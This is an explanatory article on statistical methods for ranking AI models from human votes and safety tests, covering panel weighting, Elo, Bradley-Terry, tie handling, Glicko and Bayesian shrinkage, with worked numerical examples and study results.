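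The result changed when Mishra and colleagues compared each group with the rest of the crowd instead of with experts. Black groups then had the lowest scores on both measures. The researchers suggest that a crowd's collective judgement may miss harms that historically marginalised groups perceive, so they warn against excluding a group because of low scores. For anyone ranking models, the study supports checking how each group uses the scale before choosing a correction.

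### Weighting the panel to match a population

Correcting for severity makes models comparable, but the scores still reflect the panel that gave them. Weighting changes how much each group's ratings count, so that the scores reflect the people whose views the ranking should represent. Suppose model V averages 4.2 among raters under 35 and 3.2 among older raters, while model W averages 3.8 in both groups. V leads by 3.9 to 3.8 in a panel where 70% of raters are under 35, but weighting the ratings to match a population where only 30% are under 35 puts W ahead by 3.8 to 3.5.

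HUMAINE, a leaderboard from the research-panel company Prolific, applies this idea to votes. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe how 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. They then picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on each of four specific qualities.

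The researchers analysed the votes with a multilevel version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. Each AI model has an overall strength plus adjustments for the rater's age group, ethnicity and political affiliation. For a given rater, the advantage η of model i over model j is

η = (strength of i − strength of j) + (adjustments for i − adjustments for j) / √3.

The chances of a win, a tie and a loss for model i are in the proportions e^η : ν : e^(−η), where a larger ν means more ties. To produce the final ranking, the researchers average the group adjustments, weighting each by the group's share of the census population.

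Weighting can correct only for characteristics that the researchers recorded, and HUMAINE does not include gender or education. It also adds the effects of age, ethnicity and politics together, although the DICES results suggest that combinations can matter. Petrova and colleagues checked for such interactions using the share of ties in each combination of groups. In the United States, interactions between age and politics explained only 7% of the variation, but in Britain, interactions between politics and ethnicity explained 50%. Part of the British figure may be noise, since one combination, Black supporters of Reform UK, had only 26 observations.

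Small groups also limit how much weighting can help. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analysed a later version of HUMAINE with 174,000 votes on 33 models, but kept only 15 models so that each group's votes would connect them well enough to compare them. One ethnic group still had just 1,392 votes, or about 13 for each pair of models. Weighting that doubles such a group's influence also doubles the effect of its random errors.

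### How much rankings change with the people asked

The clearest evidence concerns general preference. In HUMAINE, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best model. Lower places depended more on who voted. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

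HUMAINE also asked participants to compare the models on "Trust, Ethics & Safety". Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first again, while Magistral Medium ranked twelfth, despite coming second for how smoothly it interacted. But 65% of the safety comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10% of the overall votes. Petrova and colleagues conclude that open-ended conversations rarely give people enough to judge safety by, and recommend scenarios designed for that purpose. Most participants were looking for information on topics such as health, sport and cooking, so they probably seldom made dangerous requests. The safety ranking therefore shows which models seemed more trustworthy in everyday use, but is little evidence of how they handle attempts at misuse.

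PRISM covers more countries and more contentious subjects. The researchers asked participants to discuss their values and controversial issues as well as topics of their own choice, but they still measured how much people liked the replies. Compared with the overall ranking of 21 models, Palm 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa.

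Some of those movements may be due to chance. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of 100 participants, support was spread fairly evenly among the top ten models, so the leader could easily change. Differences between regions could also partly reflect what people asked about, because Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. The data also date from late 2023, so the ranks describe obsolete models.

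Preference scores can penalize safe behavior. In PRISM, a refusal lowered a reply's score by about nine points out of 100, after adjusting for features such as length and formatting. That estimate did not distinguish refusals of harmful requests from needless ones. A model that correctly refused dangerous requests could rank lower for doing so.

A representative panel doesn't guarantee that the winner suits everyone. Kirk and colleagues simulated different groups of Americans choosing one model for the whole population. Models chosen by samples of 100 White participants pleased the population slightly more on average than models chosen by representative samples of the same size, but left non-White participants worse off. Even the most popular model was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with up to three others. These findings support publishing results by group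 alongside a weighted average.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for individual users. It used an early Chatbot Arena dataset with 13,383 users and selected the 115 who had cast at least 25 votes. These too were general preference votes. The researchers compared each user's ranking with the ranking from all votes. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry, the latter close to what unrelated rankings would give. They conclude that an overall leaderboard is a poor guide for most individuals.

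Sparse data could explain much of that result. The selected users asked about 59 questions each on average, which would give each of 20 models only about six votes. Even if a user had no real preference between a model and its rivals, chance would typically move the model's win rate over six votes about 20 percentage points above or below 50%. Both methods used the same votes, so the large gap between them suggests that estimation matters too. Elo starts every model at the same rating and moves it by at most 32 points per vote, which limits the effect of a few odd votes. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit doesn't cap how far each vote can move a rating.

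There is some evidence that users' tastes really differ. Gârbacea and colleagues predicted users' ratings of the models from the topics and style of their questions. Compared with predictions based on the average user, their error was 35% lower for Elo and 12% lower for Bradley-Terry. However, they tested this on only 18 users and chose the design of their prediction models using the same 18, which probably overstates the improvement. A better test would rank the models using random sets of votes from the whole pool, each as small as one user's. If those rankings agreed with the overall order no better than the personal rankings do, chance alone could explain why the personal rankings differ from it.

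## Turning head-to-head votes into ratings with Elo and Bradley-Terry

A win in a head-to-head vote is worth more against a strong opponent than against a weak one. The win rate counts all wins equally, which is why A came first in the four-model example after beating D 180 times. Elo and the Bradley-Terry model both account for the opponent's strength. Elo adjusts the two models' ratings after each vote, while Bradley-Terry fits every model's rating to all the votes at once.

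### How Elo works

Elo comes from chess. Before each vote, the two ratings R determine the score that model i should expect against model j:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i) / 400)).

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1. After the vote, model i's new rating is

R_i + K × (S − E),

where S is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. K is a constant that the ranker chooses, and no single vote can move a rating by more than K points.

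If two models start with equal Elo ratings and each beats the other once, the model that won last finishes ahead. Suppose both start at 1000 and K, the most a rating can change after one vote, is 32. The first winner gains 16 points and leads by 1016 to 984. The other model then has an expected score of 0.454, so its win earns 17.5 points and it finishes ahead by 1001.5 to 998.5.

In chess, favouring recent results makes sense because players improve and decline. A released AI model normally stays the same, so the order of the votes contains no information about it. A smaller K reduces the effect of vote order. With K = 4, the same two votes leave the models 0.05 points apart. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Chatbot Arena used K = 4, and *MedArena* (2026), which ranks models by clinicians' votes, copied that setting. Gârbacea and colleagues used K = 32 for their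 personal rankings.

The drawback of a small K is that ratings need many votes to move far from their starting point. For example, the 303 votes on A, B, C and D could be scored with K = 4, every model starting at 1000, and wins and losses evenly mixed within each contest. If raters compare B with A first and then A with D, A finishes about 100 points ahead of B. If they compare A with D first, A and B finish almost level, because A already has a high rating when B beats it. C's three votes can move its rating by less than 12 points, so it trails both A and B in either order.

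### Attempts to stabilise Elo

Rankers can reduce the effect of vote order by shuffling the votes many times and averaging the Elo ratings from each order. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested this on simulated contests of 1,000 votes. When one model won at least 60% of the votes, a single order usually gave stable ratings. When the models were nearly equal, their ratings repeatedly crossed, and the averages settled only after about 100 shuffles.

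Shuffling doesn't remove the influence of K. In one of their simulations, the first model had a 75% chance of beating the second, which had a 51% chance of beating the third. When ratings were averaged over 100 orders, the second model ranked below the third with K = 1 (1343 to 1361) but above it with K = 16 (1341 to 1333).

Daynauth and colleagues ran the procedure twice on their small, evenly balanced dataset, with 10,000 shuffles and K = 25, and got different ranks for the same two models. After 10,000 shuffles, the random error in each average should be less than a point, so the two models must have been practically tied. The choice of K is a more serious problem, because more shuffling can't settle it.

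Chatbot Arena's operators switched from Elo to Bradley-Terry in December 2023, after collecting more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that the change gave much more stable ratings and precise confidence intervals.

Elo is still useful when the models change. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that scores updated after each vote never settle but adapt when conditions shift, whereas a fit to all the votes does not adapt. Someone ranking a chatbot that its developer keeps updating might therefore prefer Elo, but for a fixed set of released models, this adaptation only adds noise.

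### The Bradley-Terry model

Bradley-Terry gives each model a strength θ, measured in log-odds. The chance that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = e^θ_i / (e^θ_i + e^θ_j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j)).

This is the same curve that Elo uses, on a different scale. To estimate the strengths, the ranker multiplies together the chances of all the votes that occurred. The product is the likelihood, and the best-fitting strengths are the ones that make it as large as possible. For the running example, it is

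P(A beats D)^180 × P(D beats A)^20 × P(B beats A)^60 × P(A beats B)^40 × P(C beats B)^2 × P(B beats C)^1.

The order of the votes doesn't affect this product. Adding the same number to every θ leaves all the chances unchanged, so only differences in strength matter. The ranker can therefore fix one model's strength, here D's at 0.

The comparisons form a chain, so the fit can match each contest exactly. A beat D by 180 votes to 20, which puts A ln 9 above D. B beat A 60 to 40, which puts B ln 1.5 above A, and C beat B 2 to 1, which puts C ln 2 above B.

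| Model | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| C | ln 9 + ln 1.5 + ln 2 | 3.30 |
| B | ln 9 + ln 1.5 | 2.60 |
| A | ln 9 | 2.20 |
| D | fixed | 0 |

C now looks safest, whereas A had the highest win rate. B overtakes A because it won their direct contest, and C overtakes B because of a single extra vote. If one of C's two wins had gone to B instead, C's strength would be 1.91 and it would rank below A. The fit also implies that C would beat D 27 times out of 28, although nobody has compared them. It gives the most likely strengths given these votes, but it needs a prior to account for how few of the votes involve C.

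### Fitting the strengths

Most comparison graphs contain loops, so the fit cannot match every head-to-head result exactly. The fitted strengths instead make each model's expected number of wins equal its actual number. In the example, A is expected to win 90% of 200 votes against D and 40% of 100 against B, for a total of 220, which is the number it actually won.

Software reaches this point by repeated adjustment. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which ranks AI agents by how well they play games, uses the minorization-maximization algorithm. It works with γ = e^θ and starts every model at the same value. Each pass replaces every γ with

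γ_i = W_i / Σ_j [n_ij / (γ_i + γ_j)],

where W_i is the number of votes that model i won and n_ij is the number of votes between i and j. Starting all four models at 1, the first two passes give:

| Model | Start | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.47 | 1.39 |
| B | 1 | 1.18 | 1.57 |
| C | 1 | 1.33 | 1.68 |
| D | 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The first pass treats all opponents as equal, so its values are twice the win rates and A leads. The second pass accounts for how weak D is and how strong A is, which puts C first and B second. Further passes widen the gaps until the values for D, A, B and C are in the ratio 1 : 9 : 13.5 : 27.

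### Reading the ratings

Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the Elo scale, even when they no longer use Elo's update rule. One unit of log-odds equals 400 / ln 10 points, or about 174. In the example, D is 382 points below A, 452 below B and 573 below C.

The zero point of these ratings is arbitrary. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) adds 1500 to every converted score, while *Schedule, Rank, Profile* can set the weakest model to 0. A rating of 1500 on one leaderboard therefore can't be compared with 1500 on another. The gap between two models on the same leaderboard predicts how often one should beat the other. *Arena-Rank*, the software behind LMArena's leaderboard, includes a sample ranking in which Gemini 2.5 Pro leads an earlier preview version by 26 points, so it should win about 54% of their head-to-head votes. The 95% interval is 32 points wide for the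 preview and 13 for the leader.

### Why the comparison graph must be connected

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) assumes a connected comparison graph before fitting any model. In the running example, the graph would be disconnected without C's three votes against B, and the ranker could then raise or lower C's strength by any amount without changing the probability of any observed vote.

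Even when votes connect all the models, a usable estimate is not guaranteed. If C had won all three of its votes, raising its strength would always improve the fit, so its estimate would grow without limit. Estimates are finite only if, however the models are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. New models often fail this condition because they have few votes. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* avoids the problem by slightly penalizing large strengths, which works like a weak prior.

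### What to do with ties

The basic Bradley-Terry model doesn't account for ties. A common solution, which Chatbot Arena adopted, is to count a tie as half a win for each model. A ranker can also drop ties. The choice can change the ranking, as a made-up example shows. Models X and Y each face model Z 100 times.

| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Lead over Z, ties dropped | Lead over Z, ties as half-wins |
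|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 70 | 10 | 120 points | 35 points |
| Y | 60 | 5 | 35 | 94 points | 89 points |

X looks safer if the ranker drops ties, but Y looks safer if it counts them as half-wins. Counting ties as half-wins makes sense if a tie means the two models are about equally safe. If the ties come from harmless prompts that any model could answer safely, the 30 decisive votes are better evidence of how X and Z differ.

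Arena data give some support to the second reading. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied about 160,000 votes from three datasets covering text chat, web search and images. Between 30% and 40% were ties. For each vote in order, they predicted the outcome from the current ratings and then updated the ratings. They compared four rating systems with and without updates for ties.

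Ignoring ties made the predictions slightly more accurate, even though the test included ties. The average relative improvement was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for a vote-by-vote version of Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill, a system designed for matching Xbox players. Leaving out the same number of votes at random produced no such gain.

Tang and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 to rate the prompts in 3,000 of the votes. Ties were 37% more likely than wins or losses on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. A small gap between two models' ratings barely affected how often they tied. These were general preference votes, so the findings may not carry over to prompts designed to test safety. Still, the findings are a reason to check which prompts produce ties before treating ties as evidence that two models are equal.

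Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, notes that strong chess players draw more often than weak ones. Ratings may be inaccurate if they don't account for this. Safety rankings could have a similar problem if the safest models often tie because they all refuse the same dangerous requests.

Another option is to model ties directly. With π = e^θ, Davidson's model from 1970 sets the chances of a win, a tie and a loss for model i in the proportions

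π_i : ν√(π_i π_j) : π_j,

where ν controls how common ties are. HUMAINE's formula has the same form. An earlier model by Rao and Kupper assumes that raters declare a tie when the difference between two models is too small to notice. Both make ties more likely between models of similar strength, which Tang and colleagues hardly saw in their data.

Ameli and colleagues found that these models fitted ties in Chatbot Arena poorly, with errors above 10%. A single value of ν could not describe every pair, so they let the tendency to tie vary between chatbots. This cut the errors on ties by a factor of about 100 and also improved the fit to wins and losses.

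Chatbot Arena also lets voters say that both replies are bad. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) excludes those votes and counts other ties as half a win for each model. That may be reasonable for general preference, but in a safety test a "both bad" vote may mean that both replies were dangerous. Such a vote should lower both models' ratings relative to the other models, and neither excluding it nor counting it as a tie does that. A ranker could publish each model's share of "both bad" votes next to its rating.

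### Four algorithms on the same votes

*Ranking Unraveled* by Daynauth and colleagues compares Elo and Bradley-Terry with two other algorithms, Glicko and a Markov chain. In the Markov chain method, many simulated walkers move between models. At each step, a walker picks one of its current model's past contests at random. With a fixed probability, 0.8 by default, it then moves to the winner, or stays if its current model won. The models where walkers spend the most time rank highest.

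Glicko extends Elo by tracking how uncertain each rating is. Every model has a rating deviation σ, which falls as votes accumulate. After a batch of votes, the rating changes by

[q / (1/σ² + 1/d²)] × Σ_j g(σ_j) × (S − E),

where q is ln(10) / 400 and the sum runs over the votes in the batch. The term 1/d² measures how much information the votes provide. The factor g(σ_j) = 1 / √(1 + 3q²σ_j²/π²) gives less weight to results against opponents whose own ratings are uncertain. (Here π is the usual constant, 3.14.) The new deviation is 1 / √(1/σ² + 1/d²).

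A new model in Glicko usually starts with a deviation of 350. Suppose C starts level with B, whose deviation is 50, and wins two of their three votes. C's rating rises by about 88 points, whereas Bradley-Terry puts C 120 points above B. C's deviation falls to about 176, which is still twice the size of the gain. Both systems rank C above B, but the deviation in Glicko shows that the lead is too uncertain to mean much.

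Daynauth and colleagues ran the algorithms on the uneven Chatbot Arena votes and on the small, nearly even dataset, called SLAM. They tested three properties:

- **Transitivity.** If most raters preferred one model to a second, and the second to a third, the ranking should keep the three in that order.
- **Prediction.** Ratings fitted to 75% of the votes should predict how many of the remaining votes each model wins against each opponent. The F1 score for this test is 1 when the predictions are perfect.
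- **Sensitivity to settings.** The predictions should not depend heavily on choices such as K, which the researchers varied over 100 values.

| Algorithm | Order kept, Chatbot Arena | Order kept, SLAM | F1, Chatbot Arena | F1, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Bradley-Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

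No algorithm did best on every test. Bradley-Terry best preserved the order of majority preferences, and Elo best predicted the uneven votes. On SLAM, all four algorithms predicted equally well. Elo was the most sensitive to its settings, while Glicko's predictions stayed steady on both datasets. Bradley-Terry has no such settings to tune.

Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* reports that Glicko tended to be the most consistent, especially with uneven numbers of comparisons, while Bradley-Terry could make a newer model appear stronger than it should. The researchers recommend Glicko for large, uneven datasets and Bradley-Terry for small or evenly balanced ones, and they advise against using Elo to rank language models at all.

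The main argument for Glicko is its steadiness, since it kept fewer majority preferences in order than Elo or Bradley-Terry did on the Chatbot Arena votes. Elo's high prediction score also looks fragile, because in tests by Tang and colleagues it trailed the other three systems, including Glicko-2 and a form of Bradley-Terry, by a median of 3.6 percentage points. But the two studies tested different kinds of prediction, with Daynauth and colleagues predicting totals for each pair and Tang and colleagues predicting individual votes, including ties, in the order they arrived.

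Daynauth and colleagues' explanation for Bradley-Terry's weak predictions is also incomplete. They argue that it overestimates models that win very often, such as GPT-4 Turbo, with 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. However, a maximum-likelihood fit makes each model's predicted total wins equal its actual total in the votes used for fitting. With more than 16,000 votes, the fit should not greatly overestimate GPT-4 Turbo's overall strength against the opponents it faced. The errors may come from particular pairings that a single strength score can't describe, or from how the researchers implemented the fit. The warning about new models is better founded, because C reaches first place with only three votes.

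### When every model answers the same questions

The choice of rule matters much less when the data are complete. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 29 models on multiple-choice questions about maintaining industrial equipment. To produce Bradley-Terry ratings, they treated each question as a contest between every pair of models, which a model won if it answered correctly and its rival did not. They dropped ties, where both models were right or both were wrong, leaving 633,252 wins and losses. The rank correlation between the Bradley-Terry ratings and accuracy was 0.997.

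With complete data, no model can gain an advantage by meeting weaker opponents. If ties count as half-wins, Bradley-Terry and accuracy must produce exactly the same order, for the following reasons:

1. Each extra correct answer earns a model half a win against every rival. Against a rival that answered correctly, it turns a loss into a tie. Against one that answered wrongly, it turns a tie into a win. The most accurate model therefore has the most wins.
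2. A model with a higher Bradley-Terry strength has a better chance against every opponent. If all pairs meet equally often, it must have more expected wins.
3. The fit makes expected wins equal actual wins, so the order by strength is the same as the order by wins, and therefore by accuracy.

The same reasoning applies to a safety test in which every model gets the same prompts and passes or fails each one. Converting the results to Bradley-Terry ratings would rank the models in the same order as their pass rates.

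Dropping ties weakens this guarantee, because some pairs then have more decisive questions than others. De Silva and colleagues report one notable exception to the close agreement, Llama 3.1 405B, which ranked 24th by Bradley-Terry but higher by accuracy. They suggest it answered many easy questions correctly but lost to models that could solve harder ones.

The two orders can also differ when a ranker uses only a sample of the comparisons. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (Levtsov and Ustalov, 2025) compared nine systems for detecting toxic comments. All nine had classified the same 63,812 comments, but the researchers sampled only a few hundred comparisons for each pair of systems. When they reduced each system's output to toxic or not toxic, 88% of comparisons were ties. With ties counted as half-wins, the Bradley-Terry ranking correlated with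 accuracy at 0.93. On a sentiment test where about two thirds of comparisons were ties, the correlation was 0.69. Sampling may not explain the whole difference, because the order on the sentiment test stayed stable across random samples. A ranker with complete results can rule out sampling error by using all of them.

Converting answers into contests also makes a dataset look larger than it is. The 29 models in *DiagnosticIQ* form 406 pairs, so one question can produce hundreds of wins and losses that all depend on the same answers. The questions also overlap, because De Silva and colleagues generated 5,180 of them from 118 maintenance rules. They estimate that the questions carry about as much information as 130 independent ones. Their Bradley-Terry intervals are too narrow because they assume independent questions. When the researchers compared accuracy rule by rule, they found no clear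 difference between the top two models.

Bradley-Terry also ignores how badly a model loses. Levtsov and Ustalov added long random strings to 5% of some text generators' outputs. These generators fell towards the bottom on measures of distance from a correct answer, but the Bradley-Terry ranking barely changed. This is a serious limitation for safety. Suppose one model's replies are slightly safer than a rival's 95% of the time but give usable instructions for a dangerous attack in the other 5%. If raters always choose the safer reply, Bradley-Terry will place that model about 510 points above its rival.

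## Shrinking the scores of models with little data

Model C came first in the Bradley-Terry fit because of three votes. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each score towards an average and has a stronger effect on scores based on less data. The amount of shrinkage also depends on the prior, an assumption about how widely the models' true scores vary.

### Why extreme scores in small samples are mostly luck

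Suppose 50 models each fail 10% of the time. If testers give each model 20 prompts, about six models will pass every prompt and about two will fail at least a quarter of them. A ranking would place those six above those two, although all 50 are equally safe. With 500 prompts per model, nearly all the measured failure rates would fall between 7% and 13%.

Luck also inflates the top score when every model takes the same test. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined results for 173 models on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They repeatedly drew random subsets of the tasks, ranked the models on each subset and measured how far the winner's score there exceeded its score on all 500. After scaling this excess to the full test, they estimated that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The top score on this test rose 13 times during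 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points.

Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check the method, Xu and colleagues picked the leader using half of each benchmark's tasks and scored it again on the other half. Their correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

A developer can exploit this luck by entering the same model more than once. Each copy collects its own votes, so each has its own chance of a lucky score. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) found, in simulations based on data from Arena (formerly LMArena), that some models could improve their rank substantially with one or a few copies.

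### How shrinkage works

In the simplest case, the shrunk score is

average + w × (observed score − average), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the models' true scores, and σ is the standard error of this model's observed score. When a model has little data, σ is large, so w is close to 0 and the shrunken score stays near the average.

Suppose models fail 10% of the time on average, and their failure rates have a standard deviation of three percentage points. One model has no failures in 20 tests, and another has 30 failures in 500.

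| Model | Observed failure rate | Standard error | w | Shrunk failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tests | 0% | 6.7 points | 0.17 | 8.3% |
| 500 tests | 6% | 1.3 points | 0.83 | 6.7% |

The second model now looks safer. The first may still be better, but a clean record over 20 tests is weak evidence when one in eight average models would achieve it.

Empirical Bayes methods estimate the average and τ from the same scores they shrink. If many models have had 20 tests each, chance alone should give their failure rates a standard deviation of about 6.7 points. If the observed standard deviation is 7.3 points, subtracting the variances gives an estimated τ of √(7.3² − 6.7²), or about three points.

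The best-known argument for shrinkage is a theorem that the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961. They considered three or more averages, each measured with normally distributed error of the same known size. They proved that a suitable amount of shrinkage gives a lower expected total squared error than the raw averages, whatever the true values are. The guarantee covers only the total, so shrinkage can still increase the error for a model that really is exceptional.

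Shrinkage can change a safety ranking when some models have had far fewer tests than others. If every model has the same amount of data and the same prior, shrinkage moves the scores closer together without changing their order. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses this property for pass-or-fail tests, where a uniform prior gives the same order as average accuracy.

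### Adding a prior to the Bradley-Terry fit

An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit chooses the strengths θ that make the observed votes most likely. A penalised fit instead maximises

log-likelihood − Σ θ² / (2s²),

where the sum runs over all the models. The second term is a penalty that grows as strengths move away from zero. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, explains that this is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any votes, that the strengths follow a normal distribution centred on zero. Its standard deviation is s, and a smaller s means stronger shrinkage.

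The result for the votes on A, B, C and D depends on s. The last row shows the ordinary fit, with the strengths shifted to average zero.

| Standard deviation of the prior | A | B | C | D | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (87 Elo points) | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.22 | −1.43 | B |
| 1 (174 Elo points) | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.60 | −1.72 | B |
| 2 (347 Elo points) | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.99 | −1.91 | C |
| No prior | 0.17 | 0.58 | 1.27 | −2.02 | C |

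With a prior standard deviation of 1, B looks safest in the shrunk fit. On the same 303 votes, A looks safest by win rate and C by the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. C also leads the shrunk fit once the standard deviation exceeds about 1.2, or 208 Elo points, so the choice between B and C depends on the prior.

Glickman describes the strength of a prior more intuitively. The ranker adds a "phantom" opponent with a strength of zero and gives every model some wins and an equal number of losses against it. Two wins and two losses have roughly the same effect as a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1. These four imaginary votes outnumber C's three real ones, but they hardly move the score of A, which has 300.

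A prior also keeps the score finite for a model that never loses. In the ordinary fit, that model's score would grow without limit. Scores also grow without limit whenever each pair has only one verdict and the comparisons contain no loops. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) uses comparisons of this kind to rank a model's candidate answers, and adds the penalty because it guarantees exactly one finite solution.

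A finite score can still be too high. If C had three wins out of three and the prior standard deviation were 1, C's strength would be 1.10 and B's 0.56, putting C first, 95 Elo points ahead of B.

### Choosing the width of the prior

One way to choose a prior is to estimate how likely a model that has beaten another once is to beat it again, if nothing else is known about either. A prior standard deviation of 1 implies 66%, and a standard deviation of 2 implies 81%. C overtakes B at about 70%, and reasonable people could easily give estimates on either side of that figure.

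Another way is to estimate the spread from the models themselves, as empirical Bayes does. The running example has too few models for this. Even if we knew the strengths of A, B and D exactly, those three values would give a 95% interval for the standard deviation of about 0.7 to 8.8.

A large leaderboard provides more data for choosing a prior. Hays and colleagues report that the first-placed model on Arena won 58% of votes against the twentieth, a gap of about 56 Elo points. If a ranker expects a new model's score to fall within a similarly narrow range, a prior with a standard deviation of 0.2 might be more realistic than one with a standard deviation of 1. The narrower prior would pull the score of a model with 100 votes about halfway to the average, and the score of a model with 1,000 votes about 9% of the way.

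A third option is to choose the prior by cross-validation. The ranker fits the model to most of the votes with several priors and keeps the one that best predicts the rest. Glickman did this for the 2,430 games of the 2025 Major League Baseball season. The chosen prior was equivalent to adding 40 wins and 40 losses against the phantom opponent to each team's 162 real games. Three forms of shrinkage reduced the gap between the best and worst teams by a third to two fifths. The Milwaukee Brewers stayed first under all of them, although the Philadelphia Phillies overtook the Toronto Blue Jays for second place. Shrinkage should have little effect on the order here because the teams had played almost the same number of games.

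Cross-validation works less well with sparse data. Only three of the 303 votes in the running example involve C, so the prior that best predicts held-out votes would be the one that suits A, B and D. Glickman warns that small or very one-sided datasets may not contain enough information to choose a prior this way, and suggests expert judgement instead. For new competitors, he suggests testing the prior by holding out all the games of selected competitors rather than random games.

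### When a model has no recorded failures

Safety tests often produce few failures, which makes raw failure rates misleading. Suppose one model has no failures in 50 tests and another has two in 500. Their raw rates are 0% and 0.4%, so the first model ranks as safer.

The usual prior for a failure rate is a beta distribution. A Beta(1, 19) prior has an average of 5% and acts like 20 earlier tests with one failure. The estimated rate is then

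(failures + 1) / (tests + 20).

This gives 1/70, or 1.4%, for the first model and 3/520, or 0.6%, for the second, which now ranks as safer. The order is still uncertain, because under this prior the first model, with 50 tests, has a 31% chance of being safer. It would need 154 tests in total without a failure for its estimate to fall below the second model's.

The ranking also depends on the failure rate chosen for the prior. If that rate is below about 1.6% and the prior still has the weight of 20 tests, the model with the clean record returns to first place. Someone testing well-defended commercial models might reasonably expect a rate that low.

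Passing all of 50 tests is weak evidence of a low failure rate. A model with a true failure rate of 5.8% would still have a 5% chance of passing all 50, so the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate is 5.8%. For two failures in 500 tests, the limit is 1.3%. To show with the same confidence that a model meets the 0.1% maximum failure rate for AILuminate's top grade, testers would need about 3,000 tests without a failure.

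### What a prior does to real rankings

The most direct measurement comes from mathematics tests rather than safety tests. Hariri and colleagues ran 20 models 80 times on each problem in four sets of 30 competition problems. They treated the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 runs as correct, then tried to recover it from a single run.

The prior came from one extra answer per problem from each model, produced by greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next piece of text. The other runs included some randomness. The prior made the single-run rankings steadier, reducing the standard deviation of their agreement with the full ranking by 16% to 52%, depending on the test.

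The prior made the rankings more accurate on three of the four tests. Average agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, rose by 0.049 on BrUMO'25, 0.020 on AIME'24 and 0.008 on AIME'25, but fell by 0.022 on HMMT'25, the hardest of the four. With all four tests pooled, the prior lowered agreement from 0.865 to 0.786. It helped most where greedy and random answers ranked the models similarly, and lowered agreement where the two rankings differed most. Its effect faded quickly with more runs.

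These results suggest that a prior based on related evidence can make a ranking look more stable while moving it away from the right order. Hariri and colleagues recommend using such a prior only if a small pilot sample first shows that the two sources agree.

*Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (2026) tests empirical Bayes intervals on about 41,000 Arena votes covering 298 pairs of models. But it includes only pairs with at least 100 votes, so it offers little guidance for a model like C.

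### The case against shrinking safety scores

The main argument for shrinkage is that it reduces average error. A ranker who publishes raw scores will repeatedly put lightly tested models at the top, and those models will drop in the ranking as more data arrives.

Critics can object that an average score is the wrong default for safety. Under the prior with a standard deviation of 1, a fifth model with no votes would get a strength of 0. It would rank just behind A and far ahead of D, which has lost 180 votes. A developer that suspects its model is worse than average would therefore do better by keeping it out of the tests. The zero is only a best guess, with an uncertainty as wide as the prior, which is a good reason to publish the uncertainty. But a reader who looks only at the order will still see an untested model in fourth place out of five.

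Shrinkage also makes truly bad models look better. In Glickman's baseball example, the Colorado Rockies were clearly the worst team, with a raw strength of −0.98, which shrinkage raised to between −0.64 and −0.58. With the phantom opponent, the estimated chance that the best team would beat them fell from 80% to 71%. In a safety ranking, a similar change would understate the danger of the worst model. The phantom opponent distorts a true outlier less than a normal prior does, because its pull levels off at extreme strengths, where a normal prior pulls hardest.

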